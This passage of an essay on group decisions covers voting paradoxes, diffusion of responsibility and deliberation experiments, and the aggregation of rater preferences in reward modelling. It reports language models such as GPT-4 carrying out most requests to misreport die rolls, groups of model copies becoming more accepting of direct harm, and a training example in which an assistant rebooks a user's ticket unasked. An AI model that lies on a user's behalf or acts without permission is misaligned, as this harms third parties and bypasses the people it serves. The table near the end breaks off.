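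Brams and colleagues looked for real examples. In 1990, voters in Los Angeles County faced 28 statewide propositions, and not one of about 1.8 million ballots matched the county's result on all of them. Brams and colleagues don't find this very surprising, since 268 million combinations of yes and no were possible. Three environmental bond issues on the same ballot are a better example. Fewer than 6% of voters supported the winning combination, which approved two and rejected the other, while 26% voted for all three and 25% voted against all three. In 1993, the US House of Representatives passed both President Clinton's budget and the North American Free Trade Agreement, although only 18% of its members voted for both.

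One remedy is to let people vote on whole packages. In the town with two farms, three packages would tie for first place with three votes each, so whichever won would have the support of less than a quarter of the voters. Brams and colleagues suggest letting people approve several packages or rank them, but the number of packages doubles with every new proposal.

Voting on one proposal at a time, so that people know the earlier results, doesn't reliably solve the problem either. *Strategic Sequential Voting in Multi-Issue Domains* examines voters who are perfectly rational and know one another's preferences. They can still end up with a package near the bottom of everyone's ranking, and almost every other package can be one that all of them would have preferred.

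### Polls that leave out the act

These paradoxes differ from the mistake of the official who polled 63 onlookers about the outcome and then ordered the push. List calls the questions a group decides its "public agenda", and the only question on the onlookers' agenda was about the outcome.

The councillors, by contrast, did vote on whether they could flood the farm without consent, and they said yes. Their problem came from combining the answers. The official could have corrected his mistake by adding a question about the push, but if the clerk adds a question about the gate, he learns that the council contradicts itself and still has to decide which of its answers to follow.

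If the group votes on the act and treats that vote as final, a majority of the voters will have approved what the group does. But the voters need a full description of the act, or they may approve two gates without knowing that the farmers will get nothing.

Pettit doubts that a group can avoid the dilemma for long by voting only on what to do, because its old decisions limit its new ones. He imagines a political party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defense. In September it has to decide whether to cut other spending. If most members vote against the cuts, the party's three decisions may be inconsistent. If the party follows its earlier votes instead, it may commit itself to cuts that most members oppose.

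The council could reach the same position without voting on the gate. Suppose that in one year it resolved that protecting the town matters more than protecting farmland, in the next it accepted a report that only the gate could stop a major flood, and in the third it declared that it could override landowners in an emergency. When the river rises, an engineer, or an AI system that the council has told to follow its recorded decisions, could find every premise in the minutes. But the minutes would not show whether any councillor had accepted all three.

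## Responsibility when many approve and no one decides

Suppose the engineer finds the three resolutions in the minutes and opens the gate, and the farmer loses her house. Each councillor can say that she never voted to flood the farm, and the engineer can say that he only followed the council's decisions. People often call this a diffusion of responsibility, which can mean that each councillor feels less responsible than if she had opened the gate by herself, that other people blame her less, or that she actually is less responsible. The first two don't prove the third, because people can feel too little guilt and assign too little blame. Psychologists have studied the feelings and the blame, while philosophers disagree about whether responsibility itself can shrink, or even vanish, when many people take part.

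### Bystanders and mice

The psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané made the idea famous in "Bystander Intervention in Emergencies" (1968). Students sat in separate rooms, talked over an intercom, and heard one of the others apparently have a seizure. Of those who thought nobody else was listening, 85% went for help before the seizure ended. The figure fell to 62% when they thought one other person could hear, and to 31% when they thought four others could. Darley and Latané suggested that when others are present, each person feels only part of the duty to help and expects only part of the blame for not helping.

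In a group decision, a person who objects often can't prevent the harm. *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (Falk, Neuber and Szech, 2020) reports an experiment on this situation. Participants in Bonn could take €10 and have a healthy young mouse gassed, or take nothing and let it live. (The mice were surplus laboratory animals that would otherwise all have died, which participants learned only afterwards.) Of the 124 people who each decided alone about one mouse, 46.0% chose to kill it. Another 128 people decided in groups of eight, without knowing what the others chose. If even one member chose to kill, all eight mice died, but only those who chose to kill received €10. In these groups, 58.6% of people chose to kill, and the mice died in every group.

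The rule accounts for most of those deaths. If each person in a group still had a 46% chance of choosing to kill, fewer than 1% of groups would have saved their mice, and the chance of all 16 groups losing theirs would have been 89%.

Even the rise from 46% to 59% need not come from a weaker sense of responsibility. Falk and colleagues attribute it to what people expect their choice to achieve. Suppose a participant thinks the deaths of eight mice are four times as bad as €10 is good. Deciding alone, she would refuse the money. In a group, her refusal saves the mice only if the other seven refuse too. If she puts the chance of that at 20%, refusing is worth 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 to her and the money is worth 1, so she takes it. She may feel fully responsible for any difference she makes but expect to make very little. Consistent with this explanation, participants were more likely to kill if they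 thought their choice was unlikely to matter. But 17.9% of those who were certain that refusing was useless still refused.

A second experiment replaced each mouse with a €15 donation to a charity for children with cancer. Of the people who decided alone, 39.7% took €10 for themselves instead. In groups of eight, where one selfish choice destroyed the whole group's donation, 58.3% did. When people unexpectedly had to choose again, the share taking the money rose by another 12.5 percentage points in the groups and by less than one point among those who decided alone. In another version, group members chose in turn and could see the earlier choices. Of the 153 people who chose after somebody had already destroyed the donation, 145 took the money. It is hard to blame them, since refusing would no longer have helped anyone.

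### Voting for the money

In these groups a single person could bring about the harm, unlike in a majority vote. In *Voting and (im)moral behavior*, Hansson, Persson and Tinghög (2022) expected voting to make people more selfish, for much the same reasons, and tested this in three experiments.

In the first study, 574 Swedish students chose between 63 kronor for themselves and the same amount for measles vaccines. Some decided individually, and others voted in groups of 49, with the majority's choice applied to everyone. In the second, 704 people in groups of five could each take 30 tokens from a donation to charity, again either individually or by majority vote. The third had 705 participants and a different voting rule, under which each group member proposed an amount between 0 and 30 tokens and everyone received the middle amount.

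| Experiment | What the figures measure | Deciding alone | Deciding in a group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falk and colleagues, mice | Share who chose to kill | 46.0% | 58.6% |
| Falk and colleagues, charity | Share who took the money | 39.7% | 58.3% |
| Hansson and colleagues, first | Share who took the money | 21.1% | 21.4% |
| Hansson and colleagues, second | Average share of four charities from which people took money | 51% | 44% |
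| Hansson and colleagues, third | Average number of tokens taken, out of 30 | 16.7 | 17.2 |

Voting did not make people more selfish in any of the three experiments, and in the second it made them somewhat less selfish. The results of the first are compatible with an increase of up to about seven percentage points. But in the second and third, there was also no link between how selfishly people voted and how likely they thought their vote was to be decisive.

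One reason for the difference may be how people were paid. In the mouse experiment, a person who chose to kill received €10 whatever the others did, and expected to add little harm. Under majority rule, a vote for the money benefits the voter and harms the charity only if it changes the result. When a vote is unlikely to matter, the expected gain therefore shrinks as much as the expected harm. Hansson and colleagues also suggest that people may expect better behavior of themselves and each other when they vote.

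Voting Footbridge is closer to these votes than to the mouse experiment, because nobody pays an onlooker for voting yes. The experiments therefore give little reason to think that onlookers who would refuse to push someone alone would vote for the push just because voting feels less serious. But the experiments involved taking money from charities, and people might treat a vote to kill someone differently.

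### Blaming each member less

Outsiders seem to judge people less harshly for harm they cause together than for harm they cause alone. In *Diffusion of punishment in collective norm violations*, Keshmirian, Hemmatian and colleagues (2022) asked 1,002 Americans to read four short stories and rate how much punishment a character deserved, from 1 to 7. In one story, Stacey notices that a climbing harness is faulty, straps Kate into it and lets her climb first, and Kate falls to her death. Some participants read only stories in which the character acted alone, while others read versions in which two more people joined in. The stories also varied in whether the character meant any harm and whether anyone died.

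Participants recommended less punishment for a member of a group than for someone who killed alone. The odds of a harsher rating were about 1.8 times as high for the lone killer when the killing was intentional, and about 1.5 times as high when it was an accident. When a murder attempt failed, having accomplices made no difference. Oddly, participants were harsher on groups when nobody had intended or caused any harm. Keshmirian and colleagues conclude that people divide up the responsibility for causing a death but hold each person fully responsible for what she intended.

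Their second experiment, with 752 people, tested this by comparing injuries, such as a deliberately broken leg, with acts that people find disgusting but that have no victim, such as masturbating over a singer's grave. If people discount only the causing of harm, they should judge members of a group more leniently for the broken leg but not for the graveside act. The discount was about 3 points on a 100-point scale and did not differ significantly between the two kinds of act. Among the stories that people read first, it was 6 points for injuries and 2 for victimless acts, but that difference could also have been due to chance. A third experiment, which used only victimless acts and had 479 participants, found no discount. The explanation fits the first and third experiments, but the second, which tested it most directly, did not confirm it.

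Three culprits who are each punished slightly less than a lone offender still receive more punishment in total. The law is often stricter than these participants were. In many American states, if someone dies during a felony, the law treats everyone who took part in the felony as having caused the death.

### Setting a goal and leaving out the lie

The people in all these experiments knew which act they were choosing or judging, but the argument for the push begins with people who have named only a result. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) came closest to testing what people do when they name only a result.

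Participants all saw the same ten die rolls on a screen and earned one cent for every point reported. The rolls added up to 35, so an honest report earned 35 cents, while reporting ten sixes earned 60. Some participants reported the rolls themselves. The rest had to leave the reporting to a simple computer program, which they instructed in one of three ways.

| Method | What the participant had to specify | Share who were honest |
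|---|---|---|
| Reporting in person | The number for each roll | 95% |
| Writing rules | What to report for a 1, for a 2, and so on | About 75% |
| Choosing training data | One of three sets of example reports: honest, sometimes inflated, or always six | About 50% |
| Setting a goal | A point on a dial from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | About 15% |

The first study had 597 participants. A second had 801, and people in it could choose whether to use the program. About half of those who had the choice used it, and their results were almost the same.

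Someone who gives the program rules has to state the lie explicitly, such as "if the die shows 1, report 6." If she turns a dial toward profit instead, she never has to mention a false report, even though the program can raise her pay only by misreporting. Köbis and colleagues think vague instructions make cheating easier because people can profit from it without seeing themselves as cheats.

The results also suggest how far a stated goal can depart from what people would authorize. The researchers assigned the methods at random in the first study, so the groups should have been about equally honest. If 85% of people will set a goal that requires false reports and only 25% will write a rule that produces them, then at least 60 of every 100 people would set the goal but refuse to write the rule. A program that treated the goal as permission to lie would be relying on an instruction that most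 of the people who set it were unwilling to give. Premise 3 therefore describes people's behavior poorly here, because people who endorsed a result often would not approve the act it required.

But this doesn't clear the people who set the dial. A person may want something done but be too ashamed to order it. The dial also set profit against accuracy, so an agent could reasonably infer that anyone who chose maximum profit wanted inaccurate reports. An onlooker who says she would like five people to survive doesn't suggest that she wants anybody pushed.

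The 15% figure also needs some care. Only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so a person who moved it a single notch away from accuracy counted as a cheat, and people who set it at random would have been honest 14% of the time. Their choices were evidently not random, though. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, a press release about the research, reports that over 84% were dishonest and that between a third and a half of this group cheated as much as they could. Only a sixth would have done so if they had chosen at random among the six dishonest settings. The main findings also held when Köbis and colleagues compared the reported numbers themselves.

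Loose instructions don't always have this effect. In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions in their own words, one set for a human agent and one for a chatbot. They could have asked for as much money as possible without mentioning the die, but by their own account only 25% of the instructions asked for any cheating, about the same as with written rules. Part of the dial's effect may therefore come from offering profit as a ready-made option.

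The same study found no evidence that people asked for more cheating from a chatbot than from a person. In a similar task, participants reported their earnings and paid a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross. On average, they wanted human agents to declare 85.0% of the income and chatbots 82.9%. Köbis and colleagues also asked people how guilty and how responsible they felt, but the answers showed no clear pattern, so the experiments do not show that delegation made anyone feel less responsible. Every participant decided alone, so the results are not direct evidence about large groups.

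The human agents provided some safeguard against cheating. Köbis and colleagues gave the written instructions for the die task to 975 other people and the tax task instructions to another 869. Both groups could earn a bonus by doing what the writer wanted. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, these people carried out only 42% of the requests for maximum cheating in the die task and 26% in the tax task, while GPT-4 carried out 93% and 61%. Four language models from 2023 and 2024 also received various warnings. In the die task, three of them usually kept cheating unless the user's message ended with an explicit ban on misreporting the rolls. Reminders that dishonesty violates "fairness and integrity" or that misreporting a roll is dishonest were not enough.

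People can also get a result by choosing who will act, without ordering the act itself. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* describes an experiment by Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber in which people who needed an agent to share out money tended to pick the ones who would give away least. But the same paper found that people became more cooperative when they delegated to artificial agents in a game where a group risks a shared loss unless its members contribute enough, so delegation doesn't always make people more selfish.

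### Harms that seem to be nobody's fault

In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described a "problem of many hands", in which so many officials contribute to a government's policies that it is hard to say who is responsible for the results. Pettit argued further that a group can be responsible for something even if none of its members is. If groups could not be responsible, he warned, some harms would leave a "deficit in the accounting books". *Are Individualist Accounts of Collective Responsibility Morally Deficient?* quotes this phrase in examining his worry.

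*Group Responsibility* (List, 2019) sets out an argument that List developed with Pettit. One of their examples is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the company that ran it, but the law held no individual responsible to a degree that matched the disaster.

List admits that a shortfall of this kind doesn't prove that the company was responsible, since some disasters may be nobody's fault and inventing a culprit would be wishful thinking. He therefore argues from what responsibility for a choice requires, which is the ability to make moral judgments and act on them, access to the relevant information, and control over the choice. List thinks that a well-organized company, court or state can meet these conditions through its procedures. Its acts are then the group's own,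 and responsibility for them need not be divided among the members, just as a person's acts are not the acts of her visual cortex.

If List is right, the town council may owe the farmer compensation and an apology even if Ruth, Sam and Vera each behaved reasonably. But his solution doesn't extend to a crowd. His example of a group that is not an agent is pedestrians caught in a freak stampede. The onlookers at the footbridge are slightly better organized because they have a ballot, but they have no way to gather information or reconsider a decision. People who answer a poll separately are even less organized. Group responsibility is therefore least able to fill the gap in responsibility when an official or a machine combines the opinions of strangers.

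### Could each councillor have voted differently?

In *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, Braham and van Hees (2009) thought that philosophers were too quick to conclude that individual responsibility falls short. Their later article on the problem, *Voids or Fragmentation* (2018), uses the term "responsibility void" for an outcome that results from several people's actions but for which none of them is responsible.

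On their account, a person is responsible for an outcome if she is capable of moral choice, her conduct helped to cause it, and she had a reasonable alternative that was less likely to contribute to it. Ruth, who opposed opening the gate, meets all three conditions. She voted no on the outcome and yes on necessity and permissibility, but could have voted no on all three. If each of the other two councillors was equally likely to vote either way on each question, Ruth's honest votes gave the gate a 14% chance of opening, and three no votes from her would have reduced it to under 2%. The same is true of Sam and Vera, so there is no responsibility void.

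According to Braham and van Hees, Pettit finds a void here because he assumes that members may not vote against their real opinion on a question to get the right decision. They think such strategic voting is often reasonable. It may well be for a councillor, at least when a family's house is at stake. A judge is in a harder position, since her job is to say honestly whether there was a contract. If the rules require honest answers and those answers lead to a harmful result, it seems unfair to blame her for following the rules. Responsibility may then fall on the people who designed or adopted the procedure, whom List includes among those who can share the blame for what a group does.

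The engineer's case differs again, because the council passed its three resolutions in three different years. When Ruth voted on the first, she may have had no idea that anyone would later combine it with the others. But the engineer knew what he was combining, and he could have asked the council before he opened the gate. Unless there was no time to ask, he was responsible for the flood.

Real responsibility voids, in which no one is responsible for the outcome, are easier to find outside committees. In one of Braham and van Hees's examples, two friends agree to meet but forget to say whether they mean Grand Central Station or Café Central. Each picks a place, and they miss each other. Neither is responsible for the failure to meet, because neither could have made it less likely by choosing differently. Similar failures of coordination can keep people poor.

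Braham and van Hees also prove that no procedure can prevent every void and hold everyone who is responsible to account for the same things, unless one person can dictate the outcome. Suppose a hiring committee is choosing among Ben and Alice, who are theorists, and Charlie, who is not. The vote is tied, and the chair breaks the tie in favor of Ben. A member who voted for Alice helped bring about the hiring of a theorist but not the hiring of a man, while a member who voted for Charlie helped bring about the hiring of a man but not the hiring of a theorist. Likewise, in the town that flooded both farms and paid neither farmer, a person who voted for compensation and the north gate helped flood the north farm but did nothing to deny its owner the money. The theorem applies only to decisions with at least three possible outcomes, so it does not cover a vote for or against the push.

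### One yes among sixty

If the onlookers approve the push by 60 votes to 3, each of the 60 can truthfully say that the man would have died however she voted. List points out that everyone has this excuse whenever a vote isn't close. If people were responsible only for the difference they made, 60 people could vote for a killing and none of them would be responsible for it.

List and Braham and van Hees therefore use a test from legal theory. Something counts as a cause if it is a necessary part of a set of conditions that was sufficient for the result. Among 63 voters, 32 yes votes are enough to pass the motion. Any one of the 60 yes votes, combined with 31 of the others, makes a sufficient set. Without that vote the set would not be sufficient, so each of the 60 votes helped to cause the push.

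This test identifies who contributed, but not how much each of them has to answer for. Dividing the death equally, a sixtieth to each, would mean that a large enough crowd could kill someone and leave each member almost blameless. What a voter knew also matters. If the other 62 were each equally likely to vote either way, she had about a 10% chance of casting the deciding vote, which is a serious risk of causing a death. If she was sure of a landslide, the risk was close to zero, but she was still trying to get the man pushed. In that respect she resembles the would-be murderers in Keshmirian and colleagues' stories, whom people punished no less severely when they had accomplices.

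Even people who could argue that somebody else would have done it tend to think this a poor excuse. Falk and colleagues quote Andrew Fastow, the finance chief who helped conceal Enron's losses. He said that the company would have replaced him if he had refused, but that this no more excused him than it would excuse a murderer.

Abstaining is not always safer. In Chappell's example with one utilitarian and four deontologists, the motion passes 1 to 0 if all the deontologists abstain. A single no vote would produce a tie, and a tied motion normally fails. Each of the four could therefore save the man single-handedly, which none of the 60 could do.

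Braham and van Hees similarly hold that people who voted for Ralph Nader in Florida and New Hampshire in the 2000 American presidential election were partly responsible for George W. Bush's victory, because they could have made it less likely by voting for Al Gore. Most of these voters were politically much closer to Gore than to Bush. Braham and van Hees recognize this as a drawback of democratic voting, since people may have to choose between expressing their values and avoiding responsibility for a result they dislike. An onlooker who votes yes only to express her concern for the five is in a comparable position, because her ballot still counts toward the push.

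The 60 people who told a pollster only that they would rather the five survived have a much better defense. Their answers helped bring about the official's order, but they had no reason to expect that anyone would be pushed. List makes access to the relevant information a condition of responsibility, and Braham and van Hees assume that people have it. The official did have it, so he is responsible even if all 60 are not. The 60 would have a weaker defense if the pollster had warned them that somebody would use any means necessary to produce the result they chose, and they would then be more like the people who turned the dial toward profit.

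## What groups choose when they deliberate

The 60 people who answered the pollster could not object to the push because nobody mentioned it. If the official had called a meeting instead, somebody would presumably have asked how he meant to save the five. It is unclear whether the group would then have turned him down. Psychologists have tested a similar question by comparing what people say about harmful acts when they are alone with what they say when they have to agree with others, and the results conflict.

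### What a meeting adds to a poll

In *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (2013), List, Luskin and colleagues define deliberation as discussion that is substantive, balanced and civil, meaning that people talk about the options and the reasons for preferring some of them, hear a wide range of views, and respect one another.

Onlookers who deliberated in this way would have to consider the push itself, not just the number of survivors. Those in favor would have to give reasons that the others could question, and the man on the bridge, or someone speaking for him, could object. If the group made a joint decision, its members would also have to take responsibility for it, and none of them could later claim to have only expressed a wish.

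A group that deliberates would not necessarily refuse to use one man to save five. "Five lives are more than one" is easy to say in a meeting and hard to rebut, while someone who feels that using the man is wrong may struggle to explain why. But thinking about reasons can also strengthen people's attachment to moral rules. PsyPost's *reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* describes research by Ng, Luke and Gawronski in which telling people to think about the reasons for their choices in moral dilemmas made them more sensitive to moral norms, though the researchers did not control which reasons came to mind.

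### Groups that accepted more harm

Keshmirian, Deroy and Bahrami (2022) found in *Many heads are more utilitarian than one* that groups were more willing than individuals to accept harmful acts with good results. Keshmirian's dissertation, *Moral Decisions in (and for) Groups* (2021), describes the study in detail.

In the first experiment, 73 people in 16 groups of four or five read 16 short stories in which somebody breaks a moral rule to benefit a larger number of people. In one, a journalist finds evidence that a foreign government ordered a murder in Germany. Publishing it would wreck a trade agreement that is about to create 10,000 jobs, so the journalist keeps quiet and the agreement goes through. Each participant privately rated how acceptable the character's choice was, from 1 ("not acceptable at all") to 7 ("totally acceptable"). Each group then discussed eight of the stories for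 up to three minutes each and agreed on a rating for each. Finally, everyone rated all 16 stories again in private.

The groups' ratings averaged 4.25. Before discussion, their members' private ratings of the same stories had averaged 3.99. Since 4 meant "morally neutral", the groups were only slightly accepting, and less so than their most accepting members, whose ratings averaged 4.76. When the members rated the stories alone again, their ratings returned to roughly their original level.

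The second experiment took place on Zoom, with 70 people in 15 groups. It used eight of the same stories, which the researchers chose by the size of the effect in the first experiment. The average rating rose from 3.87 in private to 4.11 in the groups, then fell to 4.01 in private again, but that drop could easily have been due to chance. Only the first experiment clearly shows people abandoning the group's view once they were alone.

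If the discussions had persuaded people, they should have kept their new opinions. Keshmirian, Deroy and Bahrami therefore suggest that people in a group feel less stress about accepting a broken rule, perhaps because they share the responsibility. In the second experiment, participants' anxiety fell between their first private ratings and the group stage. But it fell again by their final private ratings, which were not significantly more accepting than the first. If being calm made people tolerate harm, the final ratings should have been the most accepting. People may also relax as an experiment goes on, and the researchers had no comparison group that skipped the discussion.

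Curseu, Fodor and colleagues, in *"Me" versus "We" in moral dilemmas*, had found a similar shift among 221 people who decided ten dilemmas alone and then in small groups. A later study examined the causes of such shifts. Researchers can separate people's possible motives for refusing to act by writing several versions of each dilemma, varying whether the action does more good than harm and whether a moral norm counts for or against it. They then fit a statistical model to the answers to estimate how much consequences, norms and a general preference for inaction each contribute to people's choices.

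*Moral-dilemma judgments by individuals and groups* (Rokosz, Białek and colleagues, 2025) used this method and found that groups were more sensitive to consequences than individuals, with no difference in sensitivity to norms or aversion to action. The finding about norms is hard to reconcile with the stress explanation, which implies that people in groups mind breaking a norm less. The results also reflect better on the groups, since a group that pays more attention to consequences should be quicker to reject a harmful act whose benefits don't justify the harm. But in Voting Footbridge the push is certain to save more lives than it takes, so extra attention to consequences would favor pushing.

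Some researchers doubt that the shift exists. Germar, in *Compromising on Moral Issues*, reports two preregistered studies that found evidence against it. For each of ten dilemmas, participants judged how acceptable it was to maximize good results and to follow the moral rule, and how strongly morality required each option. In groups, they judged both options more acceptable and less strongly required. Germar suggests that groups settle on the least that all their members can agree on.

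Greater tolerance of either choice could also explain the earlier result. Keshmirian, Deroy and Bahrami asked only whether the harmful choice was acceptable, so a group that had become more tolerant of both choices would have looked more favorable to harm. Onlookers who find both pushing and not pushing acceptable have not told anyone to push. Germar also found that groups moved further toward the view most of their members already held, and that members' later private judgments changed too, unlike those in Keshmirian's first experiment.

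### Groups that refused more often

In *Adolescents Are More Utilitarian Than Adults in Group Moral Decision‐Making*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied 99 Chinese adults aged 18 to 26 and 84 adolescents aged 12 to 16. Each participant said what they would do in Switch and Footbridge. Groups of three friends then met online and had to reach a unanimous decision on each case.

A group's decision can differ from its members' average opinion even if discussion changes nobody's mind. If 24% of people would push and each group of three follows its majority, only about 15% of groups would push, because few groups would contain two or more supporters. The table compares the groups' decisions with estimates calculated this way, which assume that friends are no more likely to agree than strangers.

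| | Chose to act alone | Expected if groups followed their majority | Chose to act in groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults, Switch | 45% | 43% | 35% |
| Adults, Footbridge | 24% | 15% | 3% |
| Adolescents, Switch | 77% | 87% | 85% |
| Adolescents, Footbridge | 55% | 57% | 61% |

The adolescents' groups decided much as majority voting would have. The adults' groups roughly did too in Switch, where the fall from 45% to 35% was not statistically significant. But in Footbridge, only one of the 33 adult groups decided to push the man. Of the 24 adults who would have pushed him when deciding alone, 22 agreed to a group decision not to, while only one adult changed in the other direction. On average, the 22 considered the new decision more moral than their old one.

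The groups' reasons for not pushing the man off the bridge are less reassuring than the refusal itself, which many people would expect from a deliberating body, because they mostly don't mention any right of his. Jiang and colleagues report that adult groups paid most attention to "accountability", meaning that the five workers were to blame for standing on the tracks. This made up 16 of their 46 answers for not pushing. Another ten were about legal trouble for the person who pushed, and only six appealed to an equal right to life or to a principle such as that nobody may decide whether another person dies.

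A Japanese study points in the same direction. Hashimoto, Maeda and Matsumura (2022), in *Fickle Judgments in Moral Dilemmas*, asked 119 female students whether they should pull the lever in Switch. When they had five seconds to answer, 52.9% said yes. With unlimited time, 43.7% did, and after about five minutes' discussion in groups of three or four, 37.0% did. The number saying yes fell by only eight after discussion, and the students answered privately, so no group had to take responsibility for a decision. Students who didn't want to be responsible for the one person's death were less likely to pull the lever at every stage. Their agreement with statements about human dignity and rights predicted their answers much less consistently.

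Jiang and colleagues suggest that their results differ from Keshmirian's because their participants had to decide what to do themselves, while hers judged what somebody else had done. This is plausible. In the story, the journalist had already kept quiet and the jobs had followed, so participants who called the choice acceptable were judging a finished act, not giving permission for one. A friend who says "let's push him" takes on more responsibility than someone who rates a stranger's conduct 5 out of 7.

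But the studies also differ in other ways. Keshmirian's participants were German and Jiang's were Chinese. Jiang's groups were friends who discussed two life-and-death cases, while Keshmirian's discussed a mixture that included lies and secrets. Nobody has shown which of these differences matters. An experiment that gave the same groups the same dilemmas, and varied only whether they judged or decided, would be more informative than comparing these two studies.

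### Groups of language models

Language models seem to behave more like Keshmirian's groups. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues, 2025) tested six models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3. Each model first rated harmful acts on its own. Then two or three copies of it discussed the same dilemmas for six rounds, with instructions to work toward a shared judgment.

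When the act harmed someone directly, as in Footbridge, all six models rated it more acceptable in groups, although GPT-4.1 did so only in groups of three. Across the models, the odds of a higher rating were about 1.8 times as high in a group. Ratings did not change significantly when the harm was less direct, as in Switch.

Copies of one model have no differences in experience or expertise to share. The change must therefore have come from the exchange itself or from the instruction to agree, not from the pooled knowledge that people often hope deliberation will bring.

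It is less clear what the models became more sensitive to. Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues report that the six models, taken together, became more impartial, meaning more equally concerned for everyone. But when each model was analyzed separately, none became significantly more impartial, while five became more willing to accept direct harm. The models also differed from one another when the researchers varied the consequences and the norms. In groups, GPT-4.1 became more willing to break a norm when doing so produced the best result. Llama 3.3 did too, but it also became more favorable to some actions with bad results. A developer who has tested one copy of a model therefore can't assume that a committee of copies will give the same answers.

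### Juries, parliaments and ethics committees

Even if these experiments had produced consistent results, they would be weak evidence about institutions that make serious decisions. No one's life depended on the participants' answers, and no one could hold the participants to account for them. A project described by Poland's National Science Centre (NCN) still lists as an open question whether people conform to a group differently in hypothetical and real-life dilemmas.

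The experiments also left out much of the work real committees do. The researchers told participants what each act would achieve, whereas a town council has to find out whether the sandbags will hold. A group that had to establish the facts might refuse a harmful act because it doubted the benefits, or approve one because a confident engineer persuaded it. The person who would suffer was also absent, and three minutes gave participants little time to change each other's minds.

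Real institutions also have rules that limit what their members may decide. A juror must apply the law as the judge explains it, so she isn't free to acquit a killer just because the killing saved more lives than it took. A research ethics committee usually requires consent, and it may reject a study that would use people against their will before weighing the benefits. Members of parliament bargain, follow their parties and answer to voters. Some of these features make a refusal more likely, but others can help a harmful proposal pass. A small group of students who have no rules, hold no office and answer to no one isn't a small-scale version of any of these institutions.

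### When discussion puts the options in order

Deliberative Polls involve longer discussions about real policies. The organizers interview a random sample of the public, send them balanced briefing materials and bring them together for a weekend. Participants talk in small groups with trained moderators, question competing experts, and then answer the original questions again. They don't make a joint decision, but comparing their answers before and after shows how much careful discussion changes poll results.

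List and colleagues examined nine such events, covering 13 issues from electricity supply in Texas to the future of the British monarchy. On eight of the 13, the option that did best in majority comparisons with the others was different after the weekend. A poll taken beforehand would often have been a poor guide to what the same people would favor after discussing the matter.

The researchers were mainly interested in voting cycles, in which a majority prefers A to B, another prefers B to C, and another prefers C to A. A cycle cannot occur if people's preferences are single-peaked. Preferences are single-peaked when the options can be placed on a single line so that each person has a favorite and likes the others less the further they are from it in either direction. People choosing a source of electricity, for example, might come to see coal as cheap and dirty, wind as clean and expensive,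 and gas as somewhere between. Someone who cares most about the environment would then rank wind first, gas second and coal last. Someone else might rank them in the opposite order and disagree with her completely, but both rankings would fit the same line.

For each issue, List and colleagues found the line that fitted the most people's rankings and calculated the share of people it fitted. On average, this share rose by 10 percentage points over the weekend. It rose by 13 points on the ten less prominent issues but hardly changed on the other three, which people had probably already discussed a good deal. The average rise was 15 points among participants who knew more at the end and 5 points among the rest, so learning may have contributed.

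The discussions mostly helped people agree on what they were disagreeing about, which makes cycles less likely even when nobody changes their first choice. Agreement about first choices increased on only four of the 13 issues.

However, Soroush Rafiee Rad and Olivier Roy found in a 2021 article that deliberation can produce incoherent group preferences if participants hold strongly to their own opinions, according to PoliSciData's summary. People often hold strongly to their opinions on moral questions.

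A common line also wouldn't solve every problem that the floodgate council faced. The Deliberative Polls asked people to rank options, while the council's members gave yes-or-no answers to connected questions. Nor would it make any difference in Voting Footbridge, because a cycle requires at least three options. But suppose another council can leave a gate closed, open it halfway or open it fully, and its three members rank the options like this:

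| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | Closed | Fully open | Half open |
| Omar | Fully open | Half open | Closed |
| Paul | Half open | Closed | Fully open |

Iris wants to leave the farm alone, but she thinks that if the council is going to wrong the farmer, it should at least save the whole town. Omar puts the town first, and Paul wants a compromise. Two of the three prefer closed to fully open, two prefer fully open to half open, and two prefer half open to closed. So whichever option the council chooses, a majority would prefer another.

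Suppose that after a discussion Iris comes to see the options as a scale of damage to the farm and moves "half open" up to second place. The cycle disappears, and "half open" beats each of the other options by two votes to one. The council has reached a stable decision to flood part of the farm, although Iris still thinks it should leave the gate closed and the farmer has not agreed to anything.

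## AI systems that act on combined preferences

A preference-aggregating AI computes its objective or its choices from the stated or inferred preferences of many people. Most chatbots are at least partly of this kind, because the companies that train them routinely combine people's preferences. The difference between liking a result and permitting an act matters more now that many chatbots don't just answer questions but also book, buy, send and delete things, sometimes harming people who never used them.

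### How comparisons become an objective

The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) described it as the main way OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google were then making language models more capable and easier to control.

Suppose a company is training a travel assistant, and a user with a ticket for the 11:00 train says she wants to arrive earlier. In reply A, the assistant reports that it has moved her to the 9:15 for an extra £12. In reply B, it offers to make that change and waits for an answer. In reply C, it tells her how to change the ticket herself. The company shows raters two replies at a time and asks which is better. Say 75% prefer A to B, and 60% prefer B to C.

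The company then fits a reward model, a program that scores replies so that the differences between scores predict the raters' choices. The usual formula is the Bradley–Terry model, where r(A) is the score of reply A:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If two options have equal scores, the model predicts an even split. If 75% of raters prefer A to B, the odds are 3 to 1, so A has to score ln 3, or about 1.10, more than B. If 60% prefer B to C, B has to score about 0.41 more than C. Setting C's score to 0 gives A a score of 1.50, and the model predicts that 82% of raters would prefer A to C, although nobody has compared them.

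Finally, the company trains the assistant to produce high-scoring replies and penalizes it for straying too far from its earlier behavior. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives the ideal result, in which the new probability of a reply is proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(βr), where r is the reply's score and a larger β means stronger training.

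| Reply | Score | Before training | After weak training (β = 1) | After strong training (β = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: has changed the ticket | 1.50 | 20% | 47% | 91% |
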